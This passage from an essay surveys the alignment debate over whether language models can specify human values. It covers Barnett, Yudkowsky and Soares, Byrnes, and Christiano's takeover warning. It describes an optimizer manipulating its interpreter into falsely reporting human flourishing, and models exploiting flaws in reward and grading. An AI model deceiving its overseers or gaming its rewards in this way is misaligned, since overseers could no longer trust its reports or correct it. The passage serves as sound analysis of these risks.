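Inferring a person's goals relies on the same abilities as acting as a critic, but it is less demanding. The language model only has to explain what the person was trying to do in a past situation, and no actor has selected that situation to mislead it. That protection disappears if developers then train an agent on the inferred goals. Armstrong's discussion also considers an optimizer that is separate from the language model interpreting its goals. The optimizer might manipulate the interpreter into reporting "human flourishing" when people are not flourishing.

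### Which premises evidence can settle

Barnett's claim about specification requires a model that agrees with people's judgments about as well as people agree with one another. Researchers can measure this agreement, and current models probably reach that level for ordinary situations described in text. His wider strategy also requires that training produce an agent with an acceptable aim, and that the critic's remaining errors do no serious harm once an agent optimizes for its verdicts. Experiments on small actors have tested only whether the critic's verdicts stay reliable when actors are trained on them, with mixed results.

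Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that GPT-4 gives good answers. Their argument depends on the claims that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of an agent's aim, and that future agents will optimize hard enough for a slightly wrong aim to be disastrous. Both claims are empirical, but the most important evidence would come from agents too capable for researchers to test safely. Some of the exchange was only about whether "specification" means good answers about ordinary cases or a function that is safe to maximize, which is a matter of definition. In a later review, Seth Herd called Barnett's post extremely important but judged that the discussion had essentially failed to make progress.

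In 2025, Byrnes argued that making brain-like AI safe will be harder than most people who work on language models expect. He thinks there is a real problem with AI exploiting its reward function, and another with AI learning the wrong goal even from a good reward function. He thinks a good reward function would have to depend on what the AI is thinking as well as on what it does. Google's accidental experiment with a penalty on written reasoning is a warning about how rewards based on an AI's thoughts can go wrong.

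Anthropic's practice in 2026 depends on premises from both sides. In its constitution, Anthropic trusts Claude to recognize unstated standards, much as Barnett would expect, but its researchers still can't ensure that training rewards agree with that document.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, once proposed agents that choose the actions their overseer would approve of. Barnett cites this proposal as an early attempt at the specification problem, and Turner's argument is partly directed against it. In November 2026, Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Forbes Australia, the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading. A model could do this even if it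 correctly answers questions about what people want. The warning is therefore compatible with Barnett's view of how good the answers are, but it conflicts with his optimism about training an agent on them.
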